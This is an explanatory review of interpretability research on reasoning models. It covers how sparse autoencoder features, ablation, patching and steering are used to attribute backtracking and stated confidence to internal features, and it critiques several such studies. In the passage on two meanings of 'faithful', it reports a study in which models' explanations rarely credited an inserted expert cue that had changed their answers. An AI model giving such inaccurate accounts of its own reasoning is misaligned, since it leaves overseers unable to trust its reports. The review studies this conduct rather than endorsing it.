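# Attributing the behaviour of reasoning models to internal features, and testing the attributions

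## What an attribution to internal features claims

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long passage of working before it gives an answer. Some researchers try to trace what happens in that passage, such as a sudden change of approach, to particular patterns of activity inside the network. An attribution is the claim that some internal feature is responsible for some behaviour. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a model's behaviour through its internal computations. "Responsible" can mean anything from being active when the behaviour occurs to producing it, and the stronger meanings need much more evidence.

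### Reasoning models and three of their behaviours

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In each run, called a forward pass, the network takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the network runs again. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 series, work the same way, but their training leads them to write a reasoning trace before the answer. The trace is the text between a start-of-thinking token and an end-of-thinking token, and is often thousands of tokens long.

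*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) includes part of a trace in which a model looks for three prime numbers that add up to 100. After finding 2, 19 and 79, the model writes "Wait, but just to make sure there are no other combinations", tries to do without the 2, notes that three odd numbers have an odd sum, and returns to its answer. This is an example of backtracking, which means reconsidering or redoing earlier work within a trace. Words such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm" often open a backtrack and are called hesitation tokens in this report. They are convenient to study because a researcher can read their probability directly from a forward pass.

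Verbalized confidence is another behaviour that researchers try to attribute to internal features. This is the number or category a model states when asked how sure it is. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) measure it in the middle of a trace by appending an unfinished sentence about confidence on a scale from 0 to 9 and reading the model's probabilities for the ten digits.

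Reasoning models also choose whether to continue or stop. An answer proposal is a sentence in the trace that reaches an answer and after which the model could stop. The model makes an answer commitment if it stops there and backtracks if it continues. In the traces that Cheng and colleagues collected from three models, a hesitation word followed at least half of the proposals made mid-trace and about 2 percent or fewer of the final ones. Much of the extra reasoning did not change the answer. The models averaged about eight proposals per trace, but about 87 percent of traces contained only one distinct answer.

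### Activations, directions and features

Inside the network, each token position has a running vector of several thousand numbers, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds something to it. Attention layers carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, while MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the information at each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer ℓ as

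$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention layer has made its addition. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a score for each possible next token, and the scores into probabilities. Because the stream is a running sum, a researcher can ask what any one addition contributed to the score of "Wait".

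The numbers in these vectors are called activations. A direction is a vector in the same space, and researchers take it to represent one property. They often compute it as a difference in means. For confidence, they average the activations at places where the model's reported confidence is high, then subtract the average at places where it is low. This method requires examples already sorted by the property.

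Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start without labels. They answer a problem with single neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, mention a neuron that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more properties than it has neurons, so it spreads each property over many neurons. An SAE is a small separate network that tries to undo the mixing. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of feature activations $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

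$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature writes, so the rebuilt vector is a constant plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. Training minimises

$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

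The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Penalising the number of active features would target sparsity more directly, but that number provides almost no useful gradient for training. Developers usually fix the length of the decoder's columns, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without increasing sparsity, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to match.

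This loss has no term for backtracking, confidence, or what later layers do with the vector. People, or other language models, name a feature afterwards by reading the passages on which it is most active, so a name such as "uncertainty" is a hypothesis about the feature.

Later cases also use two methods related to the SAE, crosscoders and transcoders. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a crosscoder as rebuilding the activations of several layers from a single set of features, whereas an SAE rebuilds those of one layer. Some crosscoders span two models instead. A transcoder learns to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so its features approximate a step of the computation. Researchers use these features to build attribution graphs.

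### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers test whether a feature matters by changing it and observing the output. Suppose the residual stream has only three numbers, (2, 1, 3). One feature is active with strength 2 and writes the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), so it contributes (1.2, 1.6, 0) to the vector. If the rest of the network computes the score of "Wait" by adding the first two numbers, the score starts at 3.

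| Intervention | Arithmetic | New vector | Score of "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation to zero | subtract (1.2, 1.6, 0) | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | 0.2 |
| Ablation to the average, if the feature's average strength is 0.5 | subtract (1.2, 1.6, 0), add (0.3, 0.4, 0) | (1.1, −0.2, 3) | 0.9 |
| Activation patching, from a run whose vector is (0, −1, 4) | copy the other vector over | (0, −1, 4) | −1 |
| Steering with strength 5 | add 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (5, 5, 3) | 10 |

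Ablation removes a component's contribution. The simplest method is to set its activation to zero, but a feature that is always somewhat active may never be at zero in ordinary text, so many researchers substitute its average activation. In either case, the measured effect is the model's normal output minus its output after the change. Measuring this exactly takes a forward pass for every feature, so researchers with tens of thousands of features often estimate it from a gradient.

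Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) gives an example. A researcher stores the model's activations on a sentence that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, then runs the model on a sentence about the Colosseum and overwrites one component's activation with its stored value. If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that component plays a causal role in recalling the city. In the three-number example, patching replaced the whole vector, including a third number unrelated to the feature. An effect of that patch can therefore be attributed to the position as a whole, but attributing it to one feature requires a narrower patch.

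Steering adds a multiple of a direction while the model runs. The researcher chooses the strength and duration. A single addition at an answer proposal tests the choice of the next token. The method in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) adds a feature's direction repeatedly over a stretch of generated tokens, so by the end the model is also responding to its own altered text. In the table, steering raised the feature's strength from 2 to 7. If ordinary text never produces a 7, the jump in the score is evidence of how the network responds to an unusual state, but perhaps not much evidence of why it originally wrote "Wait".

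All three interventions require access to the network's activations, and the gradient estimate also requires gradients. Companies that offer closed models through an interface provide neither, so nearly all of this research uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, cite the need for this access as their reason for concentrating on Gemma 3 27B, even though they work at Google DeepMind. Models of about 7 to 32 billion parameters are a compromise between ability and cost. Even the smaller ones can reason usefully. The 8-billion-parameter model that Troitskii and colleagues studied solved 86 percent of MATH500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems.

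The compute required rises quickly with size. Every intervention needs at least one more forward pass, and a test on whole traces may require generating thousands of tokens for each feature at each strength. Training dictionaries also takes a lot of compute. Barez and colleagues report about 3,844 hours on H100 chips to train one set of cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to several layers, for a 9-billion-parameter model. Researchers can avoid part of that compute by using ready-made SAEs, which exist for models in the Gemma and Llama families. Most of what the field knows about SAE quality comes from those two families, and nobody has established how far it applies to others.

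### From "active" to "used"

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims into three types, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl: associations, or claims about what occurs together; interventions, or claims about what happens on average when someone changes a part; and counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened on one particular input had that part been different. Evidence of one type does not by itself support a claim of a later type. The attributions in this field need a somewhat finer division, given here from weak to strong.

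| Claim about a feature | Supporting check | Control |
|---|---|---|
| It is active when the behaviour occurs | Compare its activation just before the behaviour with its activation elsewhere | Passages with the same words but without the behaviour |
| It predicts the behaviour | Forecast the behaviour from its activation on new traces | Random features, shuffled labels, and the words alone |
| Changing it changes the behaviour | Steer or patch it and measure the behaviour | Random features or directions with edits of equal size; adjacent token positions |
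| It is necessary | Ablate it and see how much of the behaviour disappears | Ablation of random features, equal in number and similar in activation |
| It is sufficient | Keep or restore it alone while the rest of the network holds reference values | The same treatment of random features, or of an adjacent position |
| It is specific to the behaviour | Measure what the same intervention does to other behaviours | A list of unrelated behaviours, fixed in advance |
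| The model uses it in ordinary operation | Exchange naturally occurring values between runs, and compare the predicted effects with the measured ones | Exchanges between runs that agree on the behaviour; edits no larger than natural variation |

A feature can predict a behaviour perfectly without causing it, if some earlier computation produces both. Kumaran and colleagues found such a case. Steering at the token directly after an answer changed the confidence that Gemma stated. At the next token, a linear probe (a simple predictor fitted to the activations) could still read the confidence, but steering and patching had no effect. Without the adjacent position as a control, the probe's success would have looked like evidence of how the model computes its confidence.

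When an intervention has an effect, how strongly that effect supports an attribution depends on the control. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models multiple-choice questions together with a sentence in which an expert endorses a particular wrong option. In three models the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the model draws on this cue again when it explains its answer afterwards. In one model, a direction recovered the cue almost perfectly, and intervening on it had a clearly larger effect than intervening on a random direction of matched geometry. Many studies would have stopped at that comparison, but a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on the cue's identity. A random direction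 is therefore a weak control for any fitted direction, since fitting alone can find a sensitive part of the space.

Barez and colleagues give formulas for the next three claims. Necessity is one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to normal performance. If a model writes "Wait" with probability 0.5 after a certain kind of proposal and ablating a feature lowers this to 0.4, the feature's necessity is 0.2. Sufficiency is the share of normal performance that remains when everything except the feature is held at reference values. The two scores can differ widely. A necessary feature may have no effect without the parts that read from it. Ablating a sufficient feature may do no harm because a parallel pathway takes over, so low necessity is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a feature.

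Researchers disagree somewhat about what ablation can establish. Barez and colleagues treat necessity as an average effect over many prompts. Joshi and colleagues treat it as a counterfactual about a single input, that this output would have been different without this feature, and they hold that average effects do not settle such a claim. They still recommend testing in both directions, by removing a component from a normal run and by restoring it to a damaged one. The average is more practical for a behaviour that recurs thousands of times, but it is little help in explaining why a model backtracked at a particular step, which many readers of a trace want to know.

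Specificity is the size of the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed sizes of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. Suppose an ablation changes the probability of "Wait" by 0.1 and the probabilities of three unrelated continuations by 0.1 each. The specificity is 0.25, so "backtracking feature" is a poor name for the ablated feature. The score depends heavily on the chosen controls, since almost any feature looks specific when the controls are a few behaviours it could hardly affect. A gain in benchmark accuracy under steering does not identify a reasoning feature, so it cannot replace a measurement of specificity. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), simple interventions on wording can raise reasoning scores considerably without engaging any reasoning mechanism.

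The strongest claim is that the model uses the feature when nobody intervenes. Steering alone cannot establish this. Joshi and colleagues describe a successful steering vector as a control handle, which changes the behaviour but may mix several concepts or work through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Swapping in activations that occur naturally on another input comes closer to establishing the claim. Kumaran and colleagues moved activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, and the model's stated confidence fell. As a control, they swapped activations between two high-confidence questions, because any foreign activation disturbs a run to some extent. They also checked that their edits stayed within the differences that occur naturally between questions. Even such a result applies only to the positions, prompts and models tested. Eftekharizadeh argues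 that a failed check supports only the verdict "not established", since the model may use the same information through an untested pathway.

Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence, often because of verbs such as "encodes". They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its experiments. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers, chosen deliberately rather than at random. None had a section stating the assumptions under which its measurements would support a causal conclusion.

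### Two meanings of "faithful"

An attribution is faithful to the degree that it matches what actually causes the behaviour inside the network. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring this as the correlation, across many prompts, between the importance a method assigns to a component and the effect of intervening on that component. "Faithful" is also used to describe a chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, when the reasons in the text are the ones that determined the answer.

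An attribution to internal features can be faithful even when the model's own account is not. In Eftekharizadeh's experiments, the expert's sentence changed a large share of the answers, yet in three of the four models the explanations credited it in at most 1.8 percent of cases. Those explanations were written after the answer, but a reasoning trace could omit a cause in the same way. A researcher might still correctly locate where the sentence acts in the network, and that attribution would be faithful.

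Even an accurate reasoning trace does not show which internal features produced a behaviour. Suppose a model writes that it should check a sum, and then checks it. The text may be a true account of the reasoning, but it does not show which internal signals made "Wait" a likely next token at that point. Kumaran and colleagues observe that even when a model writes out its thinking, whether it backtracks depends on signals computed within the forward pass.

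## SAE features found from reasoning text, and tests of what they detect

An SAE for a reasoning model has tens of thousands of unnamed features, and a researcher who wants to explain backtracking must choose a few. Most studies pick features that are more active on reasoning text than on other text. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) did so with a list of ten words, and amplifying some of the resulting features raised a model's benchmark scores. George Ma and three colleagues examined hundreds of features in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, the most detailed criticism of the approach, and judged none of them to be a genuine reasoning feature. Both results can be right, because Galichin and colleagues mostly measured how features affect the output, while Ma and colleagues measured what activates them.

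### Scoring features by reasoning words

Galichin and colleagues worked mainly with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on output from the full R1. They trained an SAE on the output of layer 19, about 60 percent of the way through the network, on a billion tokens, half from ordinary conversations and half from R1's reasoning traces. The SAE has 65,536 features, of which about 85 are active on an average token, and its reconstructions explain 84.2 percent of the variance in the activations.

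To decide which words mark reasoning, they compared R1's traces with reference solutions to the same problems and listed the words whose frequency rose most in the traces. They removed words that are common in books and chose ten of the rest partly by hand, looking for words that express uncertainty, reflection or exploration, such as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively". Around each occurrence they marked a window from two tokens before the word to three after it, because they expected a feature involved in a change of approach to be active as the model nears the word as well as on the word itself.

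Let $\mu_i(R)$ be the average activation of feature $i$ inside these windows and $\mu_i(\neg R)$ its average activation everywhere else. The feature's ReasonScore is

$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i(R)}{\sum_j \mu_j(R)}\,H_i^{\alpha} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i(\neg R)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\neg R)}.$$

Each fraction is the feature's share of the activation of all features, inside the windows or outside them. The factor $H_i$ depends on how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the ten words:

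$$H_i = -\frac{1}{\log 10}\sum_{r} p_i(r)\log p_i(r),$$

where $p_i(r)$ is the feature's average activation around word $r$, divided by the sum of its averages for all ten. If the activity is even, $H_i$ is 1, and if it all falls around one word, $H_i$ is 0. Galichin and colleagues set α to 0.7. At that setting, a feature that is equally active around five of the words has its first term multiplied by 0.78, and one that is equally active around only two has it multiplied by 0.43. A pure detector of the word "wait" can't score above zero. A detector of hesitant wording in general can score very well, though, whether or not it has anything to do with the reasoning behind the words.

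They computed the score on 10 million tokens of traces and kept the top 0.3 percent of features, 200 in all. They then read the passages where each feature was active and checked which output tokens it promoted. They judged that 46 of the features represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection. The other 154 had activation patterns too ambiguous to classify with confidence.

They then steered with these features, each at twice the highest activation it had reached on a sample of traces. On MATH-500, nine of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 changed it little or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4. They then tested those nine, along with feature 3942, which shortened the traces, on AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). Some of the results are below, scored by majority vote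 over four responses, with the average trace length in thousands of tokens in brackets.

| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 61104, "uncertainty" | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 4395, "reflection" | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
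| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

The 2.2 percent performance gain and the 20.5 percent longer traces paired in the paper's abstract come from different features. Feature 4395 gained 2.2 points on MATH-500 with traces about 5 percent longer. Feature 16778 lengthened traces by 20.5 percent and gained 0.8 points. The largest gain, 13.4 points on AIME, amounts to four problems and came from the "uncertainty" feature, which shortened traces on all three benchmarks. The shorter traces are odd if the name is right, since more uncertainty might be expected to lead to more checking.

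These comparisons are with unsteered runs. Without runs steered along random features at the same strength, it is hard to know how much of the change is specific to the chosen features. Galichin and colleagues also selected nine features because they improved MATH-500 results, then reported MATH-500 results for those features, which favours features that improved the results by chance. Adding twice a feature's maximum also takes the network well outside its ordinary range.

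A different experiment in the same paper is better evidence that the features are more than word detectors. Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on the base Llama model and ordinary text, then continued its training on the reasoning model, on reasoning text, or on both. They counted each of their 46 features as present if a feature in the new SAE pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On ordinary text, none was present in either model. In the base model on reasoning text, 4 percent were present. With both the reasoning model and reasoning text, 60 or 51 percent were present, depending on which change came first. If the features only registered hesitation words, more of them should have been present in the base model when it read the same words. However, as Galichin and colleagues acknowledge, the cosine threshold would miss a feature whose direction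 had rotated during training, so some of the missing features may have been present in a slightly different form.

### Other dictionaries and other ways of choosing

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, argue that single tokens are the wrong unit, because the same word plays different roles in different contexts. They split each trace into steps about a sentence long and trained an SAE only on the activation at the delimiter that ends each step. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of R1, and the SAE had only 2,048 features. GPT-5 labelled each step as reflection (re-examining earlier steps), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or neither, and both behaviours count as backtracking in the broader sense. Zhang and colleagues averaged the features that were strongly active on reflection alone into one vector, then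 weakened or strengthened the activation's component along that vector at the end of each step. On AIME 2025 problems, the number of reflection steps was 90.5 without steering, 58.6 at the strongest suppression and 166.9 at the strongest amplification. A graded response is more convincing than a single before-and-after comparison. But the vector averages features chosen using the labels, so the result supports a claim about a direction better than a claim about any one feature that the SAE found by itself.

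Zhang and colleagues also searched for features that lower the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, concentrating the probability on fewer tokens. Steering with these features cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9, while the model solved one fewer problem out of 30. They call this a confidence vector, although low entropy is different from verbalized confidence.

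Fang and colleagues, in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, choose features by which tokens they promote instead of by when they are active. They multiplied each feature's direction by the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores, which gives the feature's direct contribution to the score of every token. They kept a feature if at least two of the ten tokens it promoted most were keywords for a strategy such as backtracking. This left 143 features in the distilled Llama model and 357 in another reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. They then steered with candidate features for 512 tokens at a time and asked a language model whether the continuation showed the strategy more clearly than an unsteered one. Of the features chosen this way, 61 percent in Llama and 52 percent in Qwen could control a strategy. When they chose the same number by ReasonScore, only 33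 and 27 percent could, so high activity on reasoning words is apparently a poor predictor of how a feature affects the reasoning.

Fang and colleagues also compared SAE steering with a baseline that directly raises the scores of the strategy's keywords, which bears on whether such features merely insert words. The baseline produced the intended strategy in 41 percent of AIME cases on average, compared with 76 percent for SAE steering. In one example, keyword boosting made the model write "another" but keep testing values of the same variable, while the steered model looked for a different approach. They conclude that the features encode strategy concepts beyond keywords.

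That conclusion needs care because the main experiments steer after the last layer. After that point, the model only rescales the activations and converts them to token scores, so adding a direction there changes every token's score in a nearly fixed pattern. The baseline comparison therefore shows that a broad pattern of words works better than a handful of keywords. The finding that control was about as strong from layer 20 onward in Qwen3-8B is more useful here, since later layers can still respond to an edit at layer 20.

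A third way to choose features is by how active they are. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model in its normal mode with the same model forced to leave its thinking section empty. They trained a separate SAE for each mode, so differences between the two sets of activations may come partly from the SAEs. They then suppressed the three most active features of the thinking mode, one at a time and only while the model was writing its trace. Each suppression damaged the mathematical formatting, and the model put its final answer in the required box in at most 10 percent of the cases where it had done so before. The output became repetitive and 107 to 454 percent longer. Suppressing feature 28634 increased the use of words and phrases such as "wait" and "let me" by 34 per thousand tokens, while suppressing feature 4416 reduced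 it by 19.

Cheng, Lu and colleagues interpret this as evidence of fragile coordination among specialised reasoning features. A simpler explanation is that removing any very active feature from the middle of a network breaks its output. Suppressing equally active features with no apparent link to reasoning would help distinguish between these explanations, but the study reports no such control.

The largest model in this line of work is the full 671-billion-parameter R1. The interpretability company Goodfire released two SAEs for it in 2025, one trained on general reasoning and one on mathematics. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports that steering failed from the first token of the trace and worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95 percent of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire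 hypothesises that the model treats this opening as part of the prompt. As support, it cites unusually large activations near the end of the opening, of a kind it normally sees at the very start of a response. Goodfire also found that steering some features too strongly returned R1 to its original behaviour, and that the text became incoherent only at still higher strengths. It describes both findings as early observations that it had not studied systematically. If they hold up, a failed steering attempt is weak evidence about a feature until someone has varied the position and strength of the steering.

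### What Ma and colleagues require of a reasoning feature

None of these studies tested whether the chosen features stay inactive on text that only resembles reasoning. Ma and colleagues define a genuine reasoning feature with that problem in mind. It must be reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text (reasoning specificity). It must not activate on non-reasoning text that merely contains typical reasoning phrases, such as "therefore" or "let us consider" (non-spurious correlation). And it must stay active when a paraphrase changes the vocabulary or style but keeps the logic (semantic invariance).

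They find candidates by contrastive selection, which means comparing each feature's activity on two bodies of text. One was a set of reasoning texts, either solutions to hard mathematics problems or answers to general questions with their reasoning written out. The other was ordinary web text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded the highest activation each feature reached anywhere in a text. They ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation:

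$$d_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{\,R}-\bar a_i^{\,NR}}{s_i}.$$

Here $\bar a_i^{\,R}$ and $\bar a_i^{\,NR}$ are the feature's average activations on reasoning and non-reasoning text, and $s_i$ is the pooled standard deviation. If a feature averages 6 on reasoning text and 4 on non-reasoning text, with a pooled standard deviation of 2.5, its d is 0.8, which by convention is a large effect. Ma and colleagues kept the 100 highest-ranked features in each configuration (a combination of model, layer, reasoning dataset and ranking method). In the main experiments, the average d of these features was between 0.68 and 1.04.

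With effects of this size, a feature's activations on the two kinds of text overlap a lot. In one configuration they ranked features directly by how well each one separates the two kinds of text, and the top 100 were on average more active on the reasoning text in only 67 percent of pairs. The selection also depended heavily on the dataset. When they ranked the features of the same Gemma model and layer once with mathematics and once with general questions, the two top-100 lists shared only between 11 and 32 features, although a feature for reasoning in general should appear in both.

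### Inserting tokens into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues next tested whether words alone can activate a candidate feature. For each feature, they found the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into web text. They put three tokens at the front, scattered them through the passage or replaced existing words with them. They also inserted pairs and triples of tokens, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. They computed Cohen's d between the altered and unaltered texts and classified the feature by the insertion method with the largest effect. A d of 0.8 or more made the feature token-driven, 0.5 to 0.8 partially token-driven, and 0.2 to 0.5 weakly token-driven. Features below 0.2, or without a statistically significant change, counted as context-dependent.

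The abstract reports 22 configurations, with between 45 and 90 percent of candidates responding to the inserted tokens. These percentages come from the 14 configurations in the main text, which cover two Gemma 3 models and the distilled Llama model, and they count weak responders as responding. The 1,400 candidates in those 14 configurations divide as follows.

| Class | Effect of inserted tokens (d) | Share of candidates |
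|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

The weak class affects how to interpret the headline number. Two bell curves whose averages are 0.2 standard deviations apart still overlap by about 92 percent, so a few words only slightly shift the activation of a weakly token-driven feature. In the other eight configurations, the share of features that responded ranged from 43 percent, in two runs on older Gemma 2 models, to 96 percent, in a run that ranked features by how often they were active. At most 8 percent of the candidates from the Gemma 2 models were strongly token-driven. How much these features depend on words evidently varies with the model or the SAE.

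Ma and colleagues also give raw activations for one Gemma 3 configuration. The average across features was 417 on web text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text, and they describe the last two as at parity. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so on a typical text the insertion closed a little over a third of the gap.

The test lacks a control for the disruption caused by inserting tokens. It compares passages that have three tokens inserted at the front with unaltered web text, but any three stray tokens would make a passage strange. Inserting equally frequent tokens that the feature does not favour would show how much of the feature's response is due to the disruption. This control probably matters most for features that respond weakly.

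### Counterexamples written by a language model

A context-dependent feature might still be responding to a style that three inserted words can't reproduce. Ma and colleagues therefore had the language model Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples. They gave it the feature's top tokens and some strongly activating passages, with the activation on every token, and it generated a hypothesis about what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of test passage: possible false positives, which were non-reasoning passages that fit the hypothesis, and possible false negatives, which were paraphrases of the activating passages that kept their meaning.

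The researchers ran every passage through the model being studied. A candidate false positive counted if the feature's activation on it exceeded half of the feature's maximum on the reasoning samples, and a candidate false negative counted if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. The procedure stopped once it had three of each, or after ten rounds.

One feature of Gemma-3-4B looked like a planning feature because it was active on passages that laid out the steps of an explanation. Gemini generated the hypothesis that it detects a sentence pattern, in which "To" and a verb are followed by "first" and then by "need" or "must". Sentences with this pattern about tourists crossing a jungle to reach a temple activated the feature strongly, but paraphrases of the original explanations without the pattern did not.

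Ma and colleagues ran the procedure on up to 20 context-dependent features per configuration, for a total of 248 in the main experiments. Gemini classified none of them as genuine and 236 as confounds with high confidence. Another 126 features from the additional models and rankings gave the same result. The paper reports the number of rounds for 153 cases, of which three quarters took one or two rounds and three reached the limit of ten.

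The strength of this evidence depends on the quality of the counterexamples, and some of the published ones are debatable. One feature was active when a text breaks a task into parts and handles them separately. Its false positives included instructions for packing china and for ironing a shirt. Both describe a plan with ordered steps, so a reader could reasonably say that the feature had detected planning, even though neither text is mathematical. Among the same feature's false negatives, a passage that multiplies 63 by 400 in two steps seems to have been paraphrased as a general remark that patterns and shortcuts make large multiplications easier. If so, the paraphrase lost the reasoning along with the wording, and the feature was correctly inactive. Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and gave the final verdict, so having people check a sample would have made the result much stronger.

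### Why sparsity may favour cue words

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect features of this kind. Suppose that an activation on reasoning text has two parts,

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g.$$

The first part is a cue that is the same in every trace, such as the word "wait". It lies along a single direction $v_1$ with strength $a$. The second part is everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, with overall size $b$, and $g$ spreads it randomly and evenly over $k-1$ further directions. Suppose also that the dictionary is perfect, with exactly one feature for each direction and all features orthogonal.

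With the usual penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$, the best code treats each direction separately. It shrinks every coordinate toward zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets to zero any coordinate smaller than that. Take $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, which makes the penalty ratio $\lambda/b$ equal to 0.2 and the threshold 0.1. A cue of strength 1 comes through as 0.9, however many other directions there are. The varied part has the same total size, but each of its coordinates is typically only $1/\sqrt{k-1}$, so the more directions it occupies, the fewer coordinates clear the threshold. The theorem bounds the expected share of its energy (its squared length) that survives:

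$$\text{surviving share} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

An intermediate step of the proof contains an exact formula for the same share. At this penalty ratio, the formula gives values well below the bound.

| Directions in the varied part | Typical coordinate | Bound on surviving share | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
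| 400 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| 900 | 0.033 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

So a sparse code can preserve a recurring word almost intact while losing nearly everything else about the reasoning, even when the dictionary has a feature for all of it. Comparing reasoning with other text would then identify the word.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that the varied part is random and spread evenly across all directions. Real reasoning presumably has recurring patterns, and an SAE with sixteen times as many features as the activation has dimensions could learn a separate feature for each common one. The result is also weaker for SAEs that keep a fixed number $K$ of active features, as many recent ones do. Ma and colleagues prove a bound for these too, but with 50 active features and 900 directions it allows up to 94 percent of the varied part to survive. They describe the theory as motivation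 for their experiments, and it can't support much more than that.

### How far the criticism reaches

The most serious limitation for studying backtracking is that the texts were only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for both a proposed answer and its reconsideration. Ma and colleagues say in their appendix that they truncated the samples to 64 tokens, which suggests that many of them were openings, and the strongly activating passages they print contain many phrases such as "First, I should consider". If Goodfire is right that R1 treats its stock opening phrase almost as part of the prompt, the first 64 tokens are an especially poor place to look for features that guide the reasoning. Also, five of the six models were not reasoning models, and all six were reading text from a dataset, not writing their own.

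The definition is also strict, because it requires a single feature to track reasoning through any change of wording. A feature that helps produce the word "Wait" at the right moment would probably fail, because it would not activate on a paraphrase without hesitation words. Yet that feature could be the one needed to explain why the model backtracked. Ma and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out features that mix a verbal cue with some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that is distributed over many features or represented nonlinearly. An SAE can also split one property among several features, and single neurons are a possible alternative unit, so the failure of individual SAE features does not show what the network represents.

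Token injection and paraphrase tests change the input and measure the feature's activation. Neither measures how the output changes when the feature changes, which was the main evidence Galichin and colleagues offered. A feature that responds only to a few discourse markers can still have a large effect on what the model writes next.

Ma and colleagues did run a small steering experiment, with the three highest-ranked features in one layer of Gemma-3-12B, at twice their maximum activation.

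| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Two of the three features cut accuracy sharply, although the abstract calls the changes minimal. Feature 1053 lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond by 24 points, to well below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. A score that low may mean many responses never reached a usable answer. These results don't show that the features have no effect on reasoning. The experiment used one strength and had no random features for comparison, so it also can't show whether the damage was specific to these features.

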